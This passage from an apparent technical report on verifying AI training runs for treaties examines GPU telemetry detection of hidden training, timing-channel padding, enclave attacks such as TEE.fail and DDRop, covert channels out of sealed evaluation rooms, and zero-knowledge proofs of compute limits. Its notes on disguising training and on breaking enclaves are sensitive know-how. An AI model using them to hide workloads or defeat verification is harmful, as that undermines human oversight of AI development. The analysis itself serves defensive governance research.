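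### When the inspector wants the signal

The same signals can help an inspector tell whether chips are training a model or only running one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine built-in readings, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second from nine types of NVIDIA chip. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Training spread over several chips was especially easy to recognise, partly because the chips exchange data in a regular pattern.

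Built-in readings pass through software that the developer controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe, which an inspector could own, around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw when the chip updated the weights, a step that mostly moves data through memory. In both studies, detection was considerably less reliable against some disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data.

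Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to the weights, the training data or the model's settings. However, an observer can still infer a setting from the readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the number of attention heads from power and temperature alone, which are two of the nine. A third, memory use, gives at least a rough idea of the model's size.

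NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable this telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Verifying secret training runs is such a use, but it is also where an inspector would most want the telemetry on. Taking readings less often is unlikely to resolve this conflict, because Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, and the attack on the A40 worked with seven readings a second. Disabling the counters may not end the leak either. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, found that delays in computation and memory still reveal activity on machines without trusted counters.

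Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different kind of check, in which the inspector records the current that a chip draws during each kind of declared work and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a model of 168 million weights, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. A continuous version raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

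The inspector needs no examples of forbidden training to set up this check, but does need recordings of everything the developer is allowed to do. The signal drifts, so recordings from a single session aren't enough. A check based on a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 16-bit samples a second, so the recording could carry up to about 3.2 million bits per second, and seven samples would exceed a 100-bit leakage budget. Most of those bits are surely noise, but the developer would struggle to prove it.

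It would be safer to keep the recordings and the detector inside the protected environment and reveal only whether any alarm occurred that day. This would release at most one bit a day, compared with up to 86,400 bits if the detector published its decision every second, but the inspector might wait a day for a warning that Kimpson's monitor typically produced in three seconds.

### Fixed release times and what they cost

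To hide the running time, the protected computer can hold each verdict until one of a few fixed release times. If there are k of them, the release time has k possible values, so it leaks at most log₂ k bits. This holds even if the inspector's program varies its running time to send a signal. With a pass-or-fail verdict included, the limit is 1 + log₂ k bits. If a job can overrun the last release time, the overrun is also a visible outcome and must be counted in k.

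The table shows the overhead for a developer that replays one million tokens for each of three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On the hardware described above, the real work takes 15 seconds, 2.2 minutes and 12.7 minutes.

| Possible release times | Most that one release time can leak | Cluster time for all three | Share of time idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any second up to 15 minutes | 9.8 bits | 15 minutes | 0% |
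| Every minute up to 15 minutes | 3.9 bits | 17 minutes | 11% |
| 1, 4 or 15 minutes | 1.6 bits | 20 minutes | 25% |
| Always 15 minutes | 0 bits | 45 minutes | 66% |

Making every job take one of three well-chosen lengths of time removes most of the leak with moderate overhead. Hiding the rest adds a large overhead because the smallest job must then take as long as the largest.

The cluster only has to wait before starting its next job if the inspector can see what it is doing. If the inspector sees only the verdict arrive, the cluster can start the next job while the developer holds the verdict back. The developer could, for example, release every verdict at six in the evening and lose hardly any computing time. This suits a treaty, where a few hours' delay rarely matters.

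If the inspector can also measure the power supply, the cluster has to fill the waiting time with dummy work, which uses electricity and must look like training. In Kimpson's tests, a classifier that caught nearly all the disguised training raised no false alarms during almost an hour of non-AI work, so multiplying random matrices would probably not fool an observer. Running real training steps on meaningless data should be more convincing.

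A constant response time should be no longer than necessary. Rowstron suggests about 20 minutes per answer for the language-model auditor, so a session of 40 questions would take more than 13 hours. The slowest of the timed questions mentioned earlier took 126 seconds, so three minutes per answer might be enough, which would reduce the session to two hours.

Random delays appear to add less overhead but give a weaker guarantee. If each delay varies by about a minute, an observer who times the same replay 100 times can average the results to estimate its true duration to within about six seconds, which is less than 1% of the example replay's duration.

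### Schedules that adjust

A fixed schedule requires the developer to know in advance how long the slowest job will take. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a more flexible method that can meet any chosen limit on leakage, with some loss of performance. The system predicts when outputs will be ready, from non-secret information only, and releases them on that schedule. An output that is ready early waits for its scheduled time. If one is late, the system switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the interval between releases.

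In a simple version, the system might release each verdict 15 minutes after its job begins and double that delay each time a job misses it, up to a maximum of 16 hours. That gives seven possible delays, or at most 2.8 bits for one job. If each of 100 jobs could use any of the seven delays, together they could leak up to 281 bits. But if the delay never shrinks, the observer can learn only when the increases happened. There are C(106, 6) ways to place them, about 1.7 billion, so the limit for all 100 jobs is 31 bits. However, one unusually slow job then delays every later verdict.

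*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a related system for ordinary software in a shared data centre. It releases output only at the end of fixed intervals, so an outside observer learns at most one bit per interval, which is whether the output was ready. Reading or writing data typically takes two or three intervals longer, but some heavy computations slowed down by less than 10%. The timing reveals nothing if the virtual processor is set slow enough never to miss a deadline, but much of the real processor then goes unused.

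### Making whole jobs look alike

Padding duration, number of chips, memory and data volume separately can leak more than padding them together. If each has three possible levels, an observer may see any of 81 combinations, which can reveal up to 6.3 bits. The two sides could instead define three job classes (small, medium and large), each with a fixed value for all four. The class then reveals at most 1.6 bits. If the developer assigns a run to a class once and uses that class for every later check, the total for the run stays at or below 1.6 bits.

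Padding data traffic adds fairly little overhead. Rounding every checkpoint up to one terabyte would add 23% to the transfer for the example model, and the fixed-size packets in Lee and colleagues' system slowed fine-tuning by only a few percent. Hiding memory use adds more overhead, because a small model that needs one server would have to reserve all 11.

Mixture-of-experts models fit badly into such classes. The one with 400 billion weights needs the memory of a large job but only 24 seconds of computing, so in a 15-minute slot the cluster would be idle 97% of the time. A separate class would avoid most of this idle time, but would reveal to the inspector that the developer is using a mixture-of-experts model.

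## Securing the hardware that runs the checks

Every limit in bits so far assumes that the machine running the check releases only the agreed output. Someone who breaks into that machine could take everything in its memory. For the example run, a check meant to release only a one-bit verdict could then leak all 6.5 trillion bits of the weights, along with any data and code the program had loaded.

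An enclave guards against this with encryption and attestation. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor. It signs attestations with a separate key that the manufacturer has certified. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, advises model owners to check a machine's attestation before letting it decrypt their weights. An inspector who can forge attestations can therefore get the weights sent to an ordinary computer. If the enclave is in the developer's own building, the danger is instead that the developer could forge a passing result, since it has no reason to steal its own secrets.

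### Weaknesses that need no physical access

Programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One program can sometimes work out what another is doing by timing its own use of the cache. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a weakness of this kind in the software that manages Intel's TDX enclaves. Each attempt reveals a single bit of protected memory, and an attacker could repeat the attack to read the memory one bit at a time. Limiting the number of questions doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't asking the verification program anything.

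Performance counters, which processors use to count events such as completed instructions, can also leak secrets. In *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, Lou, Chen and colleagues read four counters on an AMD server while a neural network ran inside its protected area, and recovered the network's sequence of layers with about 90% accuracy. They appear to have trained and tested the attack on the same 30 public networks, so a secret architecture might be harder to recover. Intel's TDX hides these counters from the machine's operator, while AMD considered the leak trivial. Lou and colleagues' defence runs extra instructions to obscure the counts, which cut the attack's accuracy to 2% and made programs about 3% slower.

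Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, but an attestation that a machine is up to date may not be reliable either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with the seed could presumably impersonate a fully updated machine.

Attestation also covers only what the processor measures. In an audit that Gloria Z discusses, the security firm Trail of Bits found that incomplete measurements were a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI system. If the measurement leaves out a start-up setting that affects how the verification program behaves, someone can change that setting and the attestation will stay the same.

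### Attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory chips. Encryption hides the data on these wires, but *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that the addresses were unencrypted, so an attacker could see which parts of memory an enclave was using. The equipment needed to do this was thought to cost around $170,000, which made the attack easy to dismiss.

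In 2025, three attacks showed that a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module could do far more for far less money. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026 (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

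| Attack | Products | Memory | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | under $1,000 | attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $200 | on TDX, reading and changing protected memory |

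These attacks exploit a compromise that manufacturers made when they moved enclaves from personal computers to servers. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel adopted simpler encryption so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The same data in the same memory location now always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also can't tell whether the memory has returned the latest value or an old one, a weakness that DDRop uses.

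Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to sign a report that any software was running in a genuine, fully updated enclave. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, but it takes only three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). DDRop's developers copied a protected machine's memory in readable form and then restored the original data, which left the victim no sign of tampering. They demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode.

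In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it does not plan a fix because such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

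The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a locked building from a company it mostly trusts. In an inspection, however, the developer needs protection that the enclave's designers never promised. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. The two sides could do this by registering each processor in a neutral data centre, but they would still have to guard the processors.

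### Confidential computing on AI chips

Replaying training also needs AI chips, and their protection is newer. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this mode does not encrypt the AI chip's memory or NVLink, the fast connection between chips. The example model's weights alone would fill the memory of at least 11 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, so the chips would have to exchange a lot of data. Sending that data through the main processor instead of NVLink is safer but slower.

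NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for memory and NVLink. In September 2025, no cloud provider yet offered the Blackwell B100 chip in a confidential configuration. In June 2026, Gloria Z still judged enclaves on AI chips less mature than those on ordinary processors.

Even with better encryption, the AI chip still depends on the processor beside it, which has to run its own enclave and confirm that the chip can be trusted. Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence by presenting the attestation of an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own. Their software passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. Blackwell's extra encryption would presumably not prevent this, because the software never has to run on the chip that provided the attestation.

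Sharing a chip adds another risk. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that bypasses the barriers between users of one NVIDIA Grace Hopper chip. The attack did not target confidential mode, and the paper's reviewers noted that it had not recovered a language model's inputs or outputs. Running each check on a dedicated machine can avoid the problem.

### When the attacker is a government

KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways to reach a server's motherboard. Both are realistic under a treaty. Cankaya warns that a government can buy identical machines and practise on them in secret. Its first attempt on the real machine may well succeed as a result.

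An attacker may not need physical access to the machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys inside their own chips, and Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify such a key could produce valid attestations without possessing a chip. All three companies are American, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that the US government had never obtained this ability, and the manufacturers have no obvious way to prove it. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

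### MIRI's design without a shared chip

Cankaya recommends giving up the search for a chip that both sides can trust. In the reference architecture Cankaya proposes for MIRI, each side brings its own computer, and the two sides need to trust only simple optical parts that both can inspect.

The evidence, including any encrypted copies, stays in the developer's facility. The inspector receives only the network taps' hashes of the traffic between the AI servers and the outside. To check something, the inspector sends a list of hashes into a sealed evaluation room, which could be as small as three server racks. The list travels over an optical link that has only a laser at the sending end and only a receiver at the room's end. The developer monitors the link for light coming out of the room.

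The developer then supplies the data behind those hashes. Splitters send identical copies to clusters belonging to the developer, the inspector and a third party. Each cluster confirms the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and applies the agreed rule. Nothing leaves the room unless the results match, though a deliberate mismatch can still leak one bit of information.

The results match exactly only if the clusters reproduce the original rounding errors, which depend on the order in which the chips added numbers. The developer therefore records the chip type, the software versions, the batch sizes and how the work was divided among chips. Exact matching also removes the spare digits in which a device could hide a message. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction for a model with 4 billion weights, about 1/100 the size of the example model, but only for inference and with software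 not yet optimised for speed.

Fast AI chips are too complex for even their owner to trust completely, so each side can use a small, simple computer to control a fast one. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs but withholds the result that the developer claims, so a corrupted AI chip can't copy it. The small computer then compares the fast one's output with the claimed result.

An optical splitter on the outgoing line sends the same light to both the developer and the inspector. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which anyone can examine under a microscope. The developer can compare the inspector's copy with its own calculation to see whether the inspector's device has added anything. A splitter has no memory, so an inspector can take one away for testing without taking any secrets.

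Even if the bits are correct, slight changes to the light's wavelength or timing could carry a hidden message. To remove any such message, the developer's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the bits out again as new light, in batches or at random times. The developer could change the verdict at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's device, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

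This arrangement controls the approved output channel well. But all three clusters process the developer's secrets in readable form, including the two that the developer has no reason to trust. Adding a third party's cluster makes a false verdict harder to produce, but it also puts the secrets on one more machine that belongs to someone else. Because the secrets aren't encrypted as they would be in an enclave, the room's physical security has to protect them.

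Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors monitor the developer's servers for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors check random samples of the optical parts and sensors, look at any tamper seals and confirm who made each device. Even after inspection, neither side trusts a chip that it did not make. The developer can require mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another, in case someone bribes or recruits one of them.

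The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it and calls its treatment of threats under-developed. The draft leaves open how to install the three clusters securely, how to power them, which device should feed in the data before the signal splits, and how many evaluation rooms to build. A room at every data centre creates more places where secrets could leak, but sharing one room means moving secrets between sites.

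### How much a hidden transmitter could send

A malicious device in the evaluation room could use radio waves, vibrations or the power cable as a covert channel. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how fast any such physical channel can carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise's. MIRI applies the formula to a power cable whose filter blocks high frequencies but lets through a band of 10 kilohertz. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the SNR is 1 and the capacity is 10,000 × log₂ 2, or 10,000 bits per second. A group of eight server racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640,000 bits per second.

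The defender can lower this limit by weakening the signal or adding noise. MIRI favours a jammer whose noise the defender's own sensors can subtract, so they can still detect a hidden signal. It expects this to reduce the limit to tens of bits per second for each cable. All the defences together would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, at most about 0.5% of the racks' price.

A channel of a few kilobits per second may be tolerable when the aim is to stop hidden workloads, but it is too fast for the evaluation room. At 5 kilobits per second, it could carry 3.8 million bits during the 13-minute replay considered earlier, and it would use up a 100-bit leakage budget in 0.02 seconds.

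Even channels that MIRI's survey sets aside as too slow to matter could leak confidential details of a training run. Researchers have sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage by varying a processor's load, which changes its magnetic field. At that speed, sending the example model's weights would take about 5,100 years, but sending the architecture, optimiser settings and data mixture would take less than three seconds.

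To keep a hidden channel below 100 bits for the whole replay, the defender would have to limit it to 0.13 bits per second. On the 10-kilohertz power cable, the signal would have to be about 110,000 times weaker than the noise. That's a demanding target, but the developer owns the building, so the inspector also needs a receiver that the developer won't find. The room is also small enough for protection that would be impractical across a data centre. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but they do little to stop slow magnetic signals or signals carried by power cables.

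The developer could prevent leaks through the power cable by running the room on batteries during a check. An eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts would use only about 2 kilowatt-hours in 13 minutes. A malicious device might still store the 41 bits of architecture and send them after the power cable is reconnected, and wiping its memory may not erase everything on a flash chip. The safest rule is probably that no computer that has handled the secrets ever leaves the site intact. CIVET's inspectors could take their machine home to look for tampering, but under this rule they would have to examine it in the developer's building.

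## Choosing what a zero-knowledge proof makes public

A zero-knowledge proof needs no shared room or trusted chip. The statement the developer proves mostly determines how much the inspector learns from it.

### What "zero knowledge" guarantees

Each proof concerns a public statement x and a private witness w, the secret data that makes the statement true. In a check on training, x might contain a compute limit and commitments to the weights and data, and w would contain the weights and data themselves. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between x and w as a circuit C, a fixed list of arithmetic operations for which C(x, w) = 0 whenever w is a valid witness for x.

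Cryptographers define zero knowledge with the help of a program called a simulator, which receives the public statement but never the witness. A proof system is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient checker V with any side information z, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every true statement x,

S(x, z) ≈ View(V, x, z),

where the right-hand side is everything V sees while checking a real proof. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. Anything V could work out from the real proof, it could therefore have worked out alone by running the simulator.

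A dishonest developer can't use the simulator to fake a proof. The simulator can choose the checker's random challenges first and then build a proof to answer them, but a real developer has to commit to its data before it knows the challenges.

*zkDL* (2023), a system for proving training steps, applies this definition. In the real version, the developer commits to the training examples, their labels and the starting weights and then computes a proof. In the simulated version, the simulator produces a commitment and a proof without having the examples, labels or weights.

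The simulator is given the public statement x, so the definition doesn't protect anything in x. Suppose the developer wants to show that the example run stayed under 4 × 10²⁵ operations. It could prove "the run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit" or "the run used some number of operations under the limit". Both proofs can be zero-knowledge, but the first reveals an 8-bit secret and the second reveals only the verdict. The developer can measure the leakage by ignoring the proof and counting the possible values of everything in the statement.

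### How a model becomes a circuit

The circuit itself is usually part of what the inspector sees. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. The output numbered i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Iⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is a weight and Iⱼ an input. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, explain how a proof system called Halo2 turns this into a table. Each row holds one weight, one input, and the running sum before and after that multiplication. One rule requires that weight × input + old sum = new sum, and another copies the new sum into the next row. A layer with three inputs and two outputs therefore takes six rows. For functions that are awkward to express this way, the table includes a list of permitted input–output pairs, and the proof shows that every pair used is on the list.

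At this rate, one 16,384 × 16,384 grid in the example model would take 268 million rows for a single token, and a grid connecting the model's two widths (16,384 and 53,248) would take 872 million.

The inspector has to know which rules the table enforces, or the developer could prove something irrelevant. A setup program therefore turns the circuit into two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. Anyone who knows the circuit can see the number of layers and their widths. Maheri and colleagues assume that the architecture is public, as earlier researchers did, and point to the trend towards open-source models. In *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), both parties also agree on the architecture before the proof begins.

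Proofs of training usually make even more public, because the circuit also has to describe how the weights change. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that such proofs do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. The privacy theorem in *zkDL* likewise covers the training data and the weights, but not the procedure. If the example developer had to publish its architecture and optimiser settings, it would disclose about 80 bits before the inspector received a verdict.

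### When the circuit's size depends on the weights

Even when the architecture is public, the circuit can reveal something about the secret weights. Developers can often set many of a model's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running sum, so Maheri and colleagues delete the circuit rows for those multiplications. Removing half the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, cut the memory needed for a proof from 120 to 61 gigabytes and the proving time from 564 to 368 seconds. The classifier's accuracy inside the proof system fell from 67.9% to 67.2%.

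But the checking key shows that the table is now shorter. An inspector who knows the architecture can calculate how long the full table would be and estimate what share of the weights is zero. The paper's privacy theorem makes this leak explicit by giving the simulator that share as an input.

Maheri and colleagues think the share is highly unlikely to affect privacy. That seems fair for a single figure, which reveals at most 6.7 bits if rounded to a whole percentage. However, they also split a larger model into 24 parts and prove each part separately. If each proof made its part's share public, the total could reach 160 bits, and a rival would learn which parts of the model tolerate the most trimming.

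They suggest adding dummy rows that have no effect on the result. Proving and checking then take longer in proportion to the number of rows added. If the full table has 100 million rows and the trimmed one has 50 million, padding it back to 100 million completely hides what share was trimmed but loses all the time saved by trimming. A faster option is to round every table up to 25, 50, 75 or 100 million rows, which limits the leak to 2 bits per table.

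Proof size can vary too. With a second technique that shrinks the lists of permitted pairs, the trimmed ResNet-20 needed a proof of 59 kilobytes instead of 85. Some systems avoid this variation by proving that they have checked a proof, and repeating the process until the result has a fixed size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes constant-size proofs for running DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

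### Hiding the architecture

Cryptographers have recently begun to hide the circuit too. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, note that existing proofs for image-recognition networks reveal the entire design, including the number and order of layers and the connections that skip layers. They report that their method hides the architecture with minor overhead. It also proves a matrix multiplication at least three times as fast as the conventional way of writing the rules.

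Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) had identified a related problem, that checking short proofs still required knowing the architecture. Their later system, described in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (2026), can handle networks with up to a billion weights, about 1/400 as many as the example model.

These methods probably can't hide a model's scale completely. The public settings have to allow for a circuit at least as large as the real one, so they reveal an upper limit on the real circuit's size. A developer can set this limit well above the real size, but may then have to use more computation to produce the proof.

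Another approach uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), whose fixed circuit represents a simple processor that can run any program. The model's architecture then becomes part of the program's private input, so the inspector can read the program without learning which model it checks.

### Proofs called "ZK" that may not hide anything

A developer also has to confirm that a product sold as "ZK" is zero-knowledge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency business often use the label for proofs that are only succinct, meaning short. The confusion arises because the two main families of short proofs, SNARKs and STARKs, can be zero-knowledge but don't have to be.

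Even a short proof can contain values calculated from the secret data. A hiding version of the proof masks these values with random numbers, while a version without masks may expose them. A 200-kilobyte proof holds 1.6 million bits, so its small size does not prevent it from leaking an architecture that can be described in 41 bits.

Product descriptions help only a little. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) compares eight virtual machines. Five are listed as supporting private inputs, StarkWare's Cairo is listed as not supporting them, and the other two have no answer listed. The comparison is almost two years old, and support for private inputs does not establish that the proof masks them.

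The developer should ask for a zero-knowledge theorem that covers the exact version and settings it will use. The theorem in *zkDL*, for example, assumes the zero-knowledge variant of a standard component called the sumcheck protocol. If an engineer used the ordinary variant instead, the proofs would still convince the inspector, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that they are zero-knowledge.

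### A blueprint for very large runs

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and expected them to expose the architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that a different design could avoid both problems. It proves randomly chosen pieces of the training run and keeps the architecture in a private file.

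Before training, the developer writes the training specification, a file that lists every operation in a training step, along with the optimiser, the number formats, the order in which chips add numbers, and the random seeds. The developer publishes a single hash that combines hashes of the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The developer hashes the dataset and weights using Merkle trees, which hash small pieces of data and then hash those hashes in pairs until one "root" remains. The developer can later prove that a piece belongs under the root without showing the other pieces.

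The inspector then picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one complete training step on them. This ties the specification to a real computation.

During training, the developer hashes six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step and adds the hashes to a public chain. Network taps between the servers hash the traffic independently. The inspector commits to a random seed in advance and reveals it only when the chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove, so the developer can't limit its cheating to parts that won't be checked.

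For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the computation and gives the intermediate values to a public checking program inside a zkVM. The program checks that the values match the published hashes and recalculates selected entries exactly. If 1% of an array's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The separate proofs are then folded into one of about 200 kilobytes, whatever the size of the model.

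Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the overhead for a run the size of the example, with a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Share of training budget |
|---|---|
| Making the chips give exactly repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% |
| Proving a mixture of small and large pieces | 0.33% |

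The first range comes from tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips. The other figures are projections. The team expects a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody had yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a full language model in the number format that chips use. Failure to produce one would require a new protocol. Work on such proofs continues, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a newer system for language models called zkLLMPoT.

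The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. It also catches widespread cheating much better than isolated cheating. If 1% of steps are false, checking 1,000 steps has only a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But the example run had roughly a million steps, so the same check would miss a single false step 99.9% of the time.

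### What the inspector could work out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that an observer could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale from the public metadata. They say the regulations they have in mind already require developers to disclose both. Disclosing them to a rival government is a different matter, though, and the paper's formal description also includes other public information.

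The public statement includes the number of training steps, the training schedule and other "public hyperparameters". If the schedule means the learning rate and batch size over time, it contains all 39 bits of the optimiser settings. The statement also includes the batch used for the first proof. This may mean only the items' positions in the dataset, which would be harmless. If it means their texts, a batch of 128 items with 2,048 tokens each would reveal up to 4.5 million bits of training data.

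The positions of the checked entries also leak information. They become public once the inspector reveals the seed, and in the paper's worked example each position consists of a row and a column. The number of columns is one of the model's widths. If the seed picks 4,605 random columns out of 16,384, the highest will typically be within about four of the last column. Widths are usually round numbers, so an observer could identify 16,384 exactly. The same method would give the second width, 53,248, to within about a dozen. Learning both widths would leak 12 bits.

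The checking program can easily close this leak by calculating the positions inside the proof, from the public seed and the private dimensions, and never releasing them.

The zero-knowledge guarantee is also weaker than the name may suggest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim it only for proofs made one after another in a single audit, not for several running at once. They also decline to claim the usual security level, a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, for the complete system. Whether someone could guess the committed values from their hashes is a separate question.

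### A running total that reveals the model's size

To enforce a compute limit, each step proof carries a public counter of the operations used so far. If F(t) is the total after step t, the proof shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, and F(t) ≤ limit.

The final value gives away the run's total compute, which an inspector limited to yes-or-no questions needed eight answers to find. The increases between steps reveal even more. By the usual estimate, a step with B tokens adds 6 × N × B operations, where N is the number of weights. An observer who knows B can calculate

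N = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (6B).

Late in the example run, each batch had 16 million tokens, so the counter would rise by about 3.89 × 10¹⁹ per step. Dividing by 6 × 16 million gives 405 billion weights. The two proofs don't have to come from neighbouring steps, since the observer can divide by 6 times the number of tokens processed between them.

Keeping the batch size secret would help only a little. Batch sizes tend to be round numbers, so the observer might narrow the model's size to 203, 405 or 810 billion weights, and a rough idea of its scale would be enough to choose among them. A graph of the counter would also change slope wherever the batch size changed, revealing part of the optimiser settings. If the counter is exact, only certain combinations of layers and widths will match it.

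The inspector doesn't need any of this to enforce the limit. The developer can keep F(t) in the private witness and publish only a commitment to it, mixed with a fresh random number so that nobody can test guesses. The checking program then confirms three things:

1. The previous commitment contains F(t − 1).
2. The new commitment contains F(t − 1) plus the operations in this step.
3. The new total does not exceed the public limit.

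A simulator can now produce the proof without knowing the total, so the inspector learns only that the run is within the limit. In systems without a virtual machine, a range proof, which Zhong and colleagues also use, can do the third job by showing that a hidden number lies in a given interval. The extra work is tiny. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one hash operation at about 75 rules in the circuit, compared with 26 trillion for the proof of a full training step.

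The public limit should come from the law or treaty rather than the developer's plans, because a developer that promised to stay under 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations would reveal its total almost as clearly as the counter does.

The number of training steps is harder to hide. The blueprint detects undeclared steps by comparing the length of the public chain with the number of exchanges that the network taps observe, so the inspector has to see that count. If the batch sizes are public too, the inspector can calculate that the run used 15.6 trillion tokens and use a scaling law to estimate the model's size, even when the total compute stays hidden. The developer should therefore move the batch sizes into the private specification. If plausible batches range from 4 to 64 million tokens, a million steps could mean anything from 4 to 64 trillion tokens.

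## Handling commitments, logs and schedules

Every check depends on records that the developer hands over beforehand or afterwards, such as hashes, logs and inspection requests. These records can reveal secrets even if the check itself releases only one bit and uses a zero-knowledge proof.

### Hashes that anyone can guess

A commitment should be binding and hiding. It is binding if the developer can't later claim that it stood for a different value, and hiding if nobody can work out the value from it. A plain hash is binding, but it hides a file only if there are too many possible files for someone to hash each one and compare.

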